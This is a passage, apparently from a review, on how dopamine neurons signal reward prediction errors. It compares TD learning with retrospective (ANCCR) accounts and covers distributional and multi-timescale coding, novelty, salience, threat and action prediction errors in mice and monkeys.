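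Namboodiri objects to this flexibility, since a researcher who had tried only the first two versions would have rejected TD learning. Qian and colleagues partly answered the objection by training small recurrent neural networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone, using only the TD error. The networks developed states similar to those in the last row, so the states need not be an arbitrary choice. By contrast, none of about 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's parameters reproduced the difference between the groups.

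### Can a reward erase a memory?

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Namboodiri's group, responds that mice partly treat different cues for the same reward as one. On this account, if odour C announces the extra water, some cue still precedes every reward, and this shared association protects the learned response to odour A. The preprint cites as support how quickly Qian's mice learned about odour C. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption after the result was known, and Namboodiri criticises TD learning for the same practice.

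The preprint's new experiments are stronger evidence because they test a prediction specific to learning by looking back from rewards. If only rewards can update the backward association, presenting the cue without reward should leave the memory intact, while presenting rewards without the cue should erase it.

Mice first learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until the mice stopped responding. For another group, unrewarded A trials were randomly mixed with B trials that were still followed by sugar half the time. When A was later followed by sugar again, the first group recovered within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had taken to learn originally, and 40% of its mice never recovered.

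Another possible explanation for the second group's difficulty is that A became a signal for the absence of reward, because it meant no sugar in sessions where B still brought it. A third group makes this less likely. These mice had five daily sessions of A alone, as in the first group, and then separate sessions of B with sugar. They also relearned A slowly, although the rewards came more than two days after they had stopped responding to it. Models in which the animal protects an old memory by inferring a new context predict that this group would recover as quickly as the first.

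In a variant of the second group's procedure, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on B trials. The mice then relearned A quickly, so dopamine at the reward seems necessary for the erasure. Qian and colleagues' neural network could not reproduce the difference between the first two groups. These results are so far the most serious challenge to TD models with inferred states, but they come from the laboratory that proposed the rival theory.

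### The time between rewards

ANCCR also makes a quantitative prediction about the speed of learning. Bayes' rule is valid only if its terms cover the same stretch of experience. The learner updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously, but the backward association only at rewards. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one must therefore change the association ten times as much:

learning per reward = constant × time between rewards.

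Burke and colleagues tested this in groups of mice that learned to expect sugar after a quarter-second tone. The gap between trials differed from group to group. The last column shows the gap multiplied by the number of trials the mice needed before they began to lick in anticipation.

| Gap between trials | Trials needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
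| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the mice needed about the same total time to learn, regardless of how many rewards they received. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after about 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed with one-hour gaps, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

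Several control groups rule out simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps learned no faster per trial when they had only six trials a day, so neither fullness nor a night's rest after every few trials explains the difference. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes each day did not speed up learning either. Extra tones during ten-minute gaps did not slow learning, and extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly. Learning per trial thus seems to depend mainly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

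The researchers separated the interval between rewards from the interval between tones by giving sugar after only half the tones. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards, about half as many as when every tone brought sugar. This also counts against existing information-based theories, which predict that the number of rewards needed stays the same. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* defends one such theory, in which learning and dopamine depend on how much a cue reveals about the timing of rewards.

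A standard TD model does not predict the interval rule. The version that Burke and colleagues tested needed more total time as the gaps grew, even though it included states between trials. When they made its learning rate proportional to the interval, its fit to behaviour improved greatly, from 445.5 to 352.7 (lower is better). ANCCR scored 347.2. The modified TD model still did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response to the tone. The experiments are therefore strong evidence for the interval rule, but weaker evidence that animals learn by looking back. ANCCR still has the advantage that it implies the rule without modification.

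The order in which dopamine signals appeared is a separate problem for TD learning. In mice that received sugar after half the tones, a dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but a dip when the sugar was missing emerged only after about 107. In the standard model, a tone that predicts reward should produce both. The dip also reached half its final size only after the response to the tone had almost stopped growing, which is not explained just by dips being harder to detect.

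### Results that would separate the theories

Changing Qian and colleagues' experiment could test their explanation against the one based on shared associations. If odour C came very shortly before the extra water, the TD model predicts that the response to odour A would fall further, because the extra reward would be nearly immediate. In ANCCR, the shorter delay should make C a more obvious cause of the water, so the protection it gives odour A should not weaken. Replacing odour C with a sound or a light would also help, because mice are less likely to confuse either with an odour. The protection should then shrink if shared associations are responsible for it.

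The memory experiment with separate sessions would be a good test of TD learning if another laboratory repeated it. To answer the criticism that TD learning is too flexible, its supporters would have to set the network, its training and its learning rate before seeing the data. If such a model predicted both the slow relearning and the interval rule, looking back from rewards would no longer be the only available explanation. To replace TD learning, ANCCR would have to predict the graded dips at missing rewards and the jumps in virtual reality without a separate assumption for each.

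## Predicting the distribution of rewards, not only the average

In the TD models described so far, the value of a cue is an average. A cue that always brings 5 drops of juice has the same value as one that brings either 0 or 10 drops with equal probability, so a learner that stores only the value cannot distinguish them. But an animal that needs 8 drops to survive the night should choose the second cue, and one that needs 4 should choose the first.

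In distributional reinforcement learning, the learner keeps many predictions for each cue instead of one, and together they describe how likely each size of reward is. Computer scientists found in the 2010s that this helped artificial agents perform better on Atari games and other tasks. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard University proposed that dopamine neurons support the same kind of learning.

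### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

The proposal needs only a small change to the simple learning rule. Each neuron i has its own prediction Vᵢ and scales positive and negative errors differently:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺(r − Vᵢ) if r is greater than Vᵢ,

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻(r − Vᵢ) otherwise.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a neuron scales positive errors by 0.3 and negative errors by 0.1. If its prediction is 5, a reward of 10 raises the prediction by 1.5 and a reward of 0 lowers it by only 0.5, so the prediction climbs over many trials. At 7.5, the increase and decrease are both 0.75, so the prediction stops climbing and fluctuates around that level. A neuron with the opposite weights settles around 2.5.

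Statisticians call this balance point an expectile. If τ is the share of the total weight that falls on positive errors, α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), the expectile is the V that satisfies

τE[(r − V)⁺] = (1 − τ)E[(V − r)⁺],

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. When τ is 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary average. The table shows where neurons with different weights settle for three cues, all worth 5 on average.

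| Weight on positive errors (τ) | Always 5 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 50 on a tenth of trials, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 25 |

The population can distinguish the cues even though the neuron in the middle row cannot. With enough neurons, one can infer the distribution of rewards from the expectiles.

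The population can learn the distribution of rewards only if each neuron's error mainly updates that neuron's own prediction. If every dopamine neuron updated the same synapses, they would all share one prediction. In Dabney's simulations, the population still learned the distribution with a good deal of mixing between neurons, but not with complete mixing. Dopamine fibres branch widely, so it is unclear whether the anatomy keeps the predictions separate enough. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025) argues that even widely branching neurons can support a distributional code.

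### Reversal points

Dabney and colleagues tested the idea on existing recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory. These recordings included about 40 optogenetically identified neurons from the experiment with seven sizes of water drop, in which the mice could not tell which size was coming. If all the neurons shared one prediction, each drop should have been either better than expected for all of them or worse for all of them.

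The dopamine neurons differed in their reversal point, the drop size at which a neuron's response changes from a dip to a burst. Among the 16 neurons from one mouse, a drop of 5 microlitres raised some neurons' firing above baseline and lowered that of others. A neuron's reversal point was similar in separate halves of the data, so the differences were not just noise.

The theory also predicts that neurons with high reversal points give more weight to positive errors, and they did. The researchers then treated each reversal point as an expectile, used the neuron's asymmetry to work out which expectile it was, and searched for a distribution of rewards that fitted them all. The result resembled the distribution of drops that the mice had received.

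A second task used cues that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% cue almost as strongly as to the 90% cue, while others responded almost as weakly as to the 10% cue. Neurons recorded at the same time in one animal differed in this way, so changes in the animal's mood or thirst cannot explain the difference.

### Other explanations for the diversity

The samples are small, and the distribution was decoded from neurons pooled across several mice. No single mouse provided enough neurons to show that its own brain held the whole distribution. Uchida's group had concluded from the same recordings in 2016 that dopamine neurons share a common response function. Dabney and colleagues say that result depended mainly on the larger drops. Allowing each neuron its own asymmetry improved the fit to the firing rates only slightly.

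The correlation between asymmetry and reversal point is the strongest part of the evidence because it is hard to explain more simply. A constant offset in each neuron's firing would create stable differences in reversal point, but in simulations it made the correlation negative. Fitting straight lines to a curved response could create a spurious positive correlation, but the correlation remained when the researchers fitted curves.

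Neurons might also become asymmetric for reasons unrelated to learning a distribution. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* describes a model in which each neuron's response to reward levels off at its own rate, so equal steps above and below the prediction produce unequal errors. The same model can learn a distribution if the neurons differ enough, so it is more a proposal about the origin of the asymmetry than a rival theory. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues report in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that dopamine neurons also differ in how they represent sounds and movements. Some of the variation in the neurons' reward responses may reflect these differences.

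The low resting rate of dopamine neurons causes a further difficulty because their firing has little room to fall. If a neuron's firing changes only a fifth as much for a negative error as for a positive error of the same size, and its synapses change in proportion to that firing, its prediction for the 0-or-10 cue settles at 8.3. Most neurons would then predict far above the average reward. For the population to cover the whole distribution, at least some of the cells that receive dopamine must respond more strongly to dips than to bursts of the same size.

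### Optimism in D1 neurons, pessimism in D2 neurons

D1 and D2 neurons could provide this correction, because D1 neurons seem to learn mostly from dopamine bursts and D2 neurons mostly from dips. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, a 2016 modelling study, had already shown how the two pathways together could learn the spread of rewards as well as their average.

In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet and colleagues (2025) looked for a distributional code in the striatum of mice. They independently varied the average amount of water, its variability and the odour that predicted it, so that a response to variability could not be mistaken for a response to a particular smell or a larger average. Striatal activity carried information about variability. Imaging and optogenetic experiments indicated that D1 neurons preferentially represent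 the upper end of the distribution and D2 neurons the lower end.

When Lowet and colleagues destroyed the dopamine supply to the striatum, the code for the distribution of rewards became disorganised, but the code for the average survived. The disorganisation supports the theory, but the survival of the code for the average is harder to explain. If all the predictions are learned from dopamine errors, that code should have been disrupted too. Perhaps the striatum also receives information about average value from the cortex.

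It is also unclear whether D1 and D2 neurons contribute to one error or two. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) compares two models. The first combines the two values and calculates a single error, while the second calculates a separate error for each pathway. In the first model, the striatum could learn about the spread of rewards even if all dopamine neurons had the same reversal point. Lowet's striatal results therefore do not confirm Dabney's account of dopamine neurons.

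Cortical neurons show a similar pattern. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found optimistic and pessimistic neurons in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. The study also measured how fast each neuron's prediction changed after good and bad outcomes. Some neurons consistently learned faster from good outcomes, and others from bad ones. These measurements test the learning rule more directly than reversal points in trained animals, which show only the result of learning.

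### Neurons with different discount factors

A single value also combines the size of a reward with its delay. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second assigns the same value, 0.5, to a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 4 in three seconds. A second neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 0.9 and 2.9, so the two neurons together can distinguish them. The ratio of the two neurons' values is (0.9/0.5)ᵗ, where t is the delay, so the delay can be calculated without knowing the size of the reward. With many neurons, the same principle (mathematically, an inverse Laplace transform) can recover the expected reward at each future moment.

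In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested this with four odours that predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They identified 78 dopamine neurons in eight mice and analysed the 50 that responded clearly enough to the odours. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, close to the 0.53 that Campbell and colleagues derived from the circuit, but neurons varied, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward five seconds away keeps 27% of its value for a neuron one standard deviation above the average and about 0.5% for a neuron one standard deviation below.

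The researchers could decode the delay from the population's responses to the odours. Decoding worked better at the three longer delays, but not at the shortest, than it did in a model with a single discount factor. They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards water. Neurons with a high discount factor in one task tended to have a high one in the other (r = 0.45). Discounting therefore seems to be partly a stable property of the cell, although with a correlation of this size, the task could also have a large effect.

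These results may help explain a long-standing mismatch between learning theory and behaviour. TD learning with one discount factor implies a constant rate of discounting, but people and animals usually discount steeply at first and then more gradually, which is called hyperbolic discounting. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that a learner made of many small learners, each with its own discount factor, discounts hyperbolically.

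Such a learner can also reverse its preference as rewards get closer. Suppose it averages the values from discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per second and has to choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.5 in two seconds. It values the first at 1 and the second at 0.8, so it takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are ten seconds further away, their values are 0.17 and 0.21, and it prefers the larger one. A learner with a single discount factor would make the same choice both times. Most of the individual neurons in Masset's study fitted constant-rate discounting better than hyperbolic discounting, as this explanation requires.

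### A gradient across the striatum

Time horizons also differ between regions of the striatum. Mohebi and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release in rats with a fluorescent sensor. When tones predicted food after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds, dopamine rose more in every region for shorter delays. The response to the 0.6-second tone was nearly as large as the response to an unexpected reward in the ventral striatum, but much smaller in the dorsolateral striatum, which helps to control rapid movements. The fitted discount rate was highest in the dorsolateral striatum, intermediate in the dorsomedial striatum and lowest in the ventral striatum.

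The regions followed the same order in how far back they tracked past rewards. In a task where the chance of reward kept changing, dopamine responses in the dorsolateral striatum depended on the last few outcomes, while those in the ventral striatum depended on a longer history. Standard TD learning does not predict that these two timescales will match, because the discount factor and the learning rate are separate settings. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that an animal has to sample more of the past to predict reliably further into the future.

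A long time horizon makes cues harder to tell apart, because a rat that looks several trials ahead can expect food soon whichever tone it hears. This may be why dopamine responses to tones that signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of food took longer to differ in the ventral striatum than in the dorsomedial striatum, and why dopamine in the ventral striatum still rose at the 0% tone after 15 days of training. A neural network with three discount factors reproduced the pattern.

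Recordings from monkeys are consistent with the gradient. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* reports that presumed dopamine neurons in the lower, inner part of the midbrain reflected rewards further in the future than those in the upper, outer part. Masset and colleagues found no relation between a neuron's discount factor and its position from side to side, but they recorded few neurons far from the midline. In the model with separate D1 and D2 errors, some regional differences in dopamine could instead arise because learned values fade faster in some parts of the striatum than in others. Measuring how long a learned response lasts without further training could help distinguish fading from discounting.

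### Size and time together

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which neurons differ both in discount factor and in the reward sizes they respond to, so the population can learn how likely each size of reward is at each future time. In mice, dopamine neurons varied in both respects, and the researchers decoded a map of reward size and time from the first 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue.

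Sousa and colleagues identified 43 neurons in six mice, 29 of them in only two animals, so this map too relies on pooling neurons across mice. The neurons had an average discount factor of about 0.9 per second, well above Masset's 0.56. At 0.9, a reward five seconds away keeps 59% of its value, and at 0.56 about 6%. Both groups found that dopamine neurons discount at different rates, but the measured rates probably depend on the task or on how researchers estimate them.

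### What animals could do with the information

Knowing the distribution would let an animal change its attitude to risk without relearning the value of each option. A hungry animal could give more weight to the optimistic predictions, and a well-fed one to the pessimistic ones. Economists have a matching theory of choice. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person who weights disappointing outcomes more heavily than pleasing ones values a gamble at an expectile. Someone who valued an equal chance of 0 or 10 at 2.5, the level where one of the neurons settles, would take a certain 3 instead.

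The spread of rewards could also guide exploration, as in the model described in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*. But a wide spread is not always a reason to explore, since an animal that already knows an option gives a reward of 0 or 10 at random has nothing more to learn by choosing it.

Different time horizons have similar uses. An earlier version of Masset and colleagues' paper included a simulated maze in which one junction required looking far ahead and another required ignoring distant, unreliable rewards. Agents with one discount factor chose correctly at most 83% of the time, while agents with two reached 94%.

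Evidence that real animals use these codes is much weaker. Raising dopamine in the striatum makes people and animals choose riskier options more often, and *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* cites work that traced this effect to D2 neurons. A distributional code could explain the effect, but so could a simpler opponent model that stores only a D1 weight and a D2 weight for each option, rather than a whole distribution. Suppose these weights are 6 and 1 for a safe option, and 9 and 4 for a risky one. Subtracting the D2 weight from the D1 weight gives both options a score of 5. If extra dopamine increases the influence of the D1 weights by 20%, the scores become 6.2 and 6.8, and the animal prefers the risky option.

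In Lowet's task, the mice received water regardless of what they did, so they had no reason to act on its variability. In a stronger test, animals would choose between a certain and a variable reward with the same average, and researchers would then silence only the optimistic or only the pessimistic neurons. They would first need a way to target those neurons, because no known genetic marker distinguishes optimistic from pessimistic neurons the way markers distinguish cell types.

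Results conflict on whether the timing information in dopamine neurons is related to behavior. In Sousa and colleagues' mice, the reward times decoded from these neurons correlated with when the animals began to lick in anticipation. Masset and colleagues estimated discounting from their mice's licking and found no correlation with the neurons' discount factors. Decoding a reward time uses the whole population, whereas each discount factor describes a single neuron and need not match the animal's own discounting. Neither study changed the neurons' discount factors to see whether the mice would wait longer.

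## Dopamine responses to novelty, information, threat and action

Optimistic, pessimistic, patient and impatient dopamine neurons all signal reward prediction errors. But dopamine also changes when an animal feels a shock, hears an unfamiliar tone or turns its head, even though none of these brings a reward. Researchers have used value, surprise, novelty and salience to explain these responses, and the four are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

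An event that harms the animal has negative value. An event is surprising if it was improbable, and novel if the animal has rarely or never encountered it. A familiar doorbell in the middle of the night is surprising but not novel. An event is salient if it commands attention because it is physically intense or matters to the animal. The table shows how dopamine should respond if it signals only one of these properties.

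| If dopamine signals | Unexpected shock | New tone that leads to nothing | Omitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in value | Dip | No change | Dip |
| Surprise | Rise | Rise whenever the tone comes without warning | Rise |
| Novelty | Rise that fades as shocks repeat | Rise that fades as the tone repeats | Little change once omissions are familiar |
| Salience | Rise that grows with the shock | Rise, larger for a louder tone | No dip |

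Only an error in value predicts the dip in dopamine activity when an expected reward is omitted, so this dip is the best evidence against replacing the value account with any of the others. Responses to shocks and new tones are harder for the value account to explain.

### Neurons excited by a warning of an air puff

*Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2009) reports recordings from 103 presumed dopamine neurons in two monkeys. In some blocks of trials, pictures signalled a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of apple juice. In others, different pictures signalled the same chances of a puff of air to the face. The picture that signalled a 100% chance of a puff excited 38 neurons, inhibited 24 and had no significant effect on the other 41. If all the neurons encoded value, it should have inhibited them all.

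In the excited group, the average response grew with the probability of the outcome, whether juice or air. This makes it unlikely that the neurons responded to the air-puff pictures just because they resembled the juice pictures. Their response was also related to how quickly the monkeys looked at the picture, as expected of a salience signal. These neurons tended to lie in the upper, outer part of the substantia nigra. The inhibited neurons lay lower and nearer the midline, some of them in the VTA.

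The air puffs themselves, when unannounced, inhibited 47 neurons and excited only 11, and those 11 did not respond when an expected outcome failed to arrive. Matsumoto and Hikosaka therefore proposed that salience explained the responses to pictures, but doubted that it explained the responses to outcomes. In mice, *Convergent Processing of Both Positive and Negative Motivational Signals* (Wang and Tsien, 2011) found that a fall or a shake excited about a quarter of presumed dopamine neurons. Most of the others fired less during the event and then more as it ended, which fits a value signal followed by relief.

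In 2016 Wolfram Schultz defended the value-error account by arguing that a dopamine response has two phases, a very brief one that reacts to a stimulus before the animal has identified it and a later one that carries the error in value. This can explain why a loud but harmless sound evokes a burst. It is less convincing for the pictures that predicted an air puff, because physical intensity cannot explain why a response grows with the probability of a puff.

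### Salience in the accumbens core

The value account should hold best in the core of the nucleus accumbens, since much of the evidence for it comes from there. In *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021) measured dopamine in this region in mice with a fluorescent sensor. When the mice learned to work for sugar, dopamine changed as a prediction error should. But it also rose in response to bitter quinine and foot shocks, and stronger shocks produced larger rises.

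In one experiment, a tone predicted a shock with 80% probability. If a shock has a value of −1, the prediction error is −0.2 when the shock comes and +0.8 when it does not. If dopamine signalled this error, it should have fallen when the shock came and risen when it did not. If it signalled only the size of the error, it should have risen both times, but four times as much when no shock came. Dopamine rose both times, but more when the shock came, which fits neither prediction.

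Physical intensity alone does not explain the dopamine response either. Over 50 mild shocks of equal strength, the response gradually disappeared. When Kutlu and colleagues then raised the current from 0.3 to 1 milliampere, the response returned, but it was no larger than the response to the first mild shock. They concluded that dopamine signals "perceived saliency", the intensity of a stimulus multiplied by the attention the animal pays to it, and that novelty increases this attention.

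They tested this by stimulating dopamine fibres when an expected shock did not come. The stimulation prevented extinction, although the mice should have lost their fear faster if dopamine signalled a better outcome than expected. However, Ximena Salinas-Hernández and colleagues had found in 2018 that exciting dopamine neurons in the VTA when the shock was omitted sped up extinction. The two groups stimulated different parts of the neurons, and the strength of stimulation may also matter, as it did in the learning-rate experiments.

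Experiments with sound have also given conflicting results. In Kutlu's mice, dopamine rose in response to white noise, but Furuyama, Ono and colleagues found that accumbens dopamine fell during noise in every animal, after a brief initial rise in some (*Noise-evoked dopamine dynamics in the nucleus accumbens and tail of the striatum*, 2026). This rise and fall resembles Schultz's two phases, with a quick reaction to the sound followed by a response to its unpleasantness.

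The salience account also does not easily explain why dopamine dips when an expected reward is omitted, because intensity multiplied by attention has no obvious way to fall below zero. Salience therefore seems to add to a value prediction error rather than replace it, at least in the accumbens.

### Novelty and later learning

Latent inhibition, the slower learning about a familiar cue, is a useful test because the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not explain it. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) played mice a tone or showed them a light 33 times in each of four sessions. They then paired this familiar cue and a new cue each with shock. The mice froze less at the familiar cue than at the new one in the first conditioning session, but not in the second.

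Accumbens dopamine was above baseline at the new cue but not at the familiar one, although the direct comparison of the two peaks narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). Conditioning the mice in a different box removed the differences in both dopamine and freezing.

While the mice were getting used to the cue, the researchers stimulated dopamine fibres during the cue in six mice, which abolished latent inhibition, and silenced them in four others, which strengthened it. According to one associative theory, latent inhibition occurs because the animal connects the cue with the box, and this connection interferes with later learning. If dopamine helped to form that connection, stimulation should have strengthened latent inhibition. The results suggest instead that dopamine keeps a cue from becoming familiar.

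Two findings weaken this conclusion. Stimulation between presentations of the cue also abolished latent inhibition, so the dopamine may have affected how the mice learned about the box. Nelson, Thur and colleagues (2011), in *Dopamine in nucleus accumbens*, found normal latent inhibition in rats after destroying dopamine fibres in the accumbens. Injecting a high dose of amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the core did abolish latent inhibition. Extra dopamine in the core can therefore prevent latent inhibition, but it is less clear that latent inhibition requires the natural dopamine response.

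Novelty also has to be separated from surprise, because a response that depends on what the animal expected cannot be a reaction to unfamiliarity alone. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, dopamine rose when familiar sounds were paired differently, although no sound was new. Iizuka, Yamaki and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens Signals Salience of Auditory Deviance*, compared a rare tone that interrupts a regular series with a sequence of many different tones, which has no regularity to break. They attribute the accumbens response in rats to the salience of the break in the pattern.

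### Novelty as a bonus

In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan showed how TD learning could accommodate responses to new stimuli. An animal that never explores will miss rewards it doesn't know about, so it can help to treat novelty as if it were rewarding. The error becomes

δ(t) = r(t) + n(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

where n is a bonus that shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. A new tone then evokes a burst that fades with repetition, as in Kutlu's mice.

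A bonus of this kind can distort learning while it lasts, because the learner may prefer a new but useless option to a good one. Kakade and Dayan also considered a bonus that depends on the change in a quantity φ, which is high in novel states:

γφ(t+1) − φ(t).

Suppose φ rises from 0 to 0.5 when a new tone starts and returns to 0 when it ends. Without discounting, the bonus is +0.5 at the start and −0.5 at the end. These cancel out, so the bonus can encourage the animal to investigate without changing which course of action is best. It also predicts a burst of dopamine activity followed by a dip, which researchers had seen in responses to new stimuli.

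The bonus explains recordings better than it explains latent inhibition. If a dopamine burst at a cue is a positive error, it should raise the value of whatever came before the cue, rather than help the animal learn faster that the cue predicts a shock. But when Kutlu and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres during a familiar cue on only the first trial of conditioning, mice learned to fear that cue as fast as a new one. An effect on attention or on the learning rate explains this result more easily.

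### Information that cannot change the reward

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) found that dopamine neurons also respond to the prospect of information. Two monkeys chose between two coloured targets. If they chose one target, a symbol showed whether a large or a small drink of water would come a few seconds later. If they chose the other, the symbol was random. Whichever target they chose, large and small drinks were equally likely and came after the same delay, so the monkeys could not use the information to get more water.

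If the two possible drinks are worth 1 and 0, standard TD learning assigns both targets a value of 0.5. The monkeys still came to choose the informative target on most trials, and their dopamine neurons fired more when it appeared. The same neurons also signalled the expected amount of water, so they seemed to represent information and water on a common scale.

Adding a reward for information to r again makes the TD equation fit the result, but it doesn't explain why early information is rewarding. A monkey may dislike uncertainty, or it may enjoy looking forward to a large drink more than it minds waiting for a small one. In 2016, Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues developed the second idea into a model in which the prediction error caused by good news amplifies the pleasure of anticipation. If so, the preference for information should grow with the delay before the reward, because there is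 more time to look forward to it.

### Threat in the tail of the striatum

The tail of the striatum, at its rear end, receives dopamine from neurons in the outer part of the substantia nigra. In 2017 William Menegas, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues measured the activity of dopamine fibres while mice learned about odours. In the ventral striatum, the response to a new odour began small and grew as the odour came to predict water, whereas in the tail it began large and shrank.

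In a second study the following year, they found that dopamine fibres in the tail responded to air puffs and loud sounds, and responded more strongly to more intense stimuli, but did not encode the value of a reward. Mice without these neurons still backed away from a threatening stimulus at first, but they did not keep avoiding it as normal mice did. Mice also avoided an option that activated these fibres. Dopamine in the tail therefore seemed to reinforce avoidance, whereas dopamine in the accumbens usually reinforces approach. These results suggest that dopamine in the tail signals a threat prediction error, the threat an animal meets minus the threat it predicted.

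In Furuyama's animals too, noise raised dopamine in the tail of the striatum, but it lowered dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. These regional differences resemble the compartments of the fly's mushroom body, a comparison that *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* also makes. If different regions receive different signals, they can learn different things from the same event. Averaging over the whole striatum would hide these differences.

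### Movement

In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded more than 300 dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice through a microscope lens. The mice ran along a virtual corridor with visual cues on both sides, then turned towards the side with more cues. Different groups of neurons responded to the cues, the mouse's position, its movements or its accuracy, and neighbouring neurons tended to respond to the same things. Most neurons also responded to reward, so the groups seem to share a reward signal and each add a signal of their own.

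Maite Azcorra and colleagues (2023) traced some of this variety to genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons. They recorded from the fibres of different subtypes in mice running on a treadmill. Fibres from neurons that express the gene *Anxa1* were active when the mice sped up and showed no detectable response to reward. Other subtypes responded to rewards or to unpleasant air puffs. A population average could therefore mix signals from different cells.

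Movement also makes recordings harder to interpret, because animals move when they expect or receive a reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* points out that responses to reward are briefer and more uniform across neurons than those related to movement, and suggests that different neurons or different modes of activity could carry the two signals. But a response to movement might itself signal a prediction error.

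### Action prediction errors

People and animals tend to repeat what they have done before, even when it no longer pays. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that such habits do not require any stored value. For each state s and action a, the learner stores a habit strength H and updates it by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(A − H(s, a)),

where A is 1 for the action the animal takes and 0 for the others. The term in brackets is the action prediction error. If a mouse goes left after a certain sound on 80% of trials, H for going left settles near 0.8. Going left then produces an error of 0.2, and going right produces an error of 0.8 for that action. The formula contains no reward, so each repetition strengthens a habit whether or not the action was useful.

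Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. It had to go to one side port if most tones were low and to the other if most were high. Destroying the dopamine neurons that project to this region made mice learn more slowly and reach a lower final accuracy.

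Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. It did not rise at the sounds and hardly changed at the reward. Three results suggested an error rather than a plain movement signal:

- The response shrank over training, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for most of the decline.
- It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound last time.
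- It grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the mouse made the same movement.

Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference. However, the researchers' regression on task events explained only about 5% of the variation in dopamine in the tail over a session, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum, so the tail signal may contain much besides an action prediction error.

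Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the signal drives learning by stimulating dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choice, on trials where the sound favoured the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that side. The stimulation did not affect the choice on the same trial, so the bias seems to have come from learning. Stimulation at the outcome did not produce this bias, and mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received stimulation in the tail. When the mice could choose freely between the ports, stimulation of the tail did not bias them, but stimulation of the ventral striatum did. Dopamine in the tail may therefore strengthen the link between a sound and an action, rather than the action alone.

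Repetition alone cannot solve the task, because a mouse that starts by choosing at random would learn only to keep choosing at random. In the researchers' model, an actor and critic trained by reward prediction errors first discover the correct choices, and the value-free system then strengthens whatever the mouse does most often. The model learned faster with both systems than with the reward system alone. Silencing D1 or D2 neurons in the tail of the striatum supported this order, since it had little effect early in training and biased choices consistently only after mice exceeded about 65% correct.

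The model also predicts that a well-established choice will persist after the reward loses its value, which is the usual test of a habit. In monkeys, the corresponding part of the striatum retains associations between objects and actions for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

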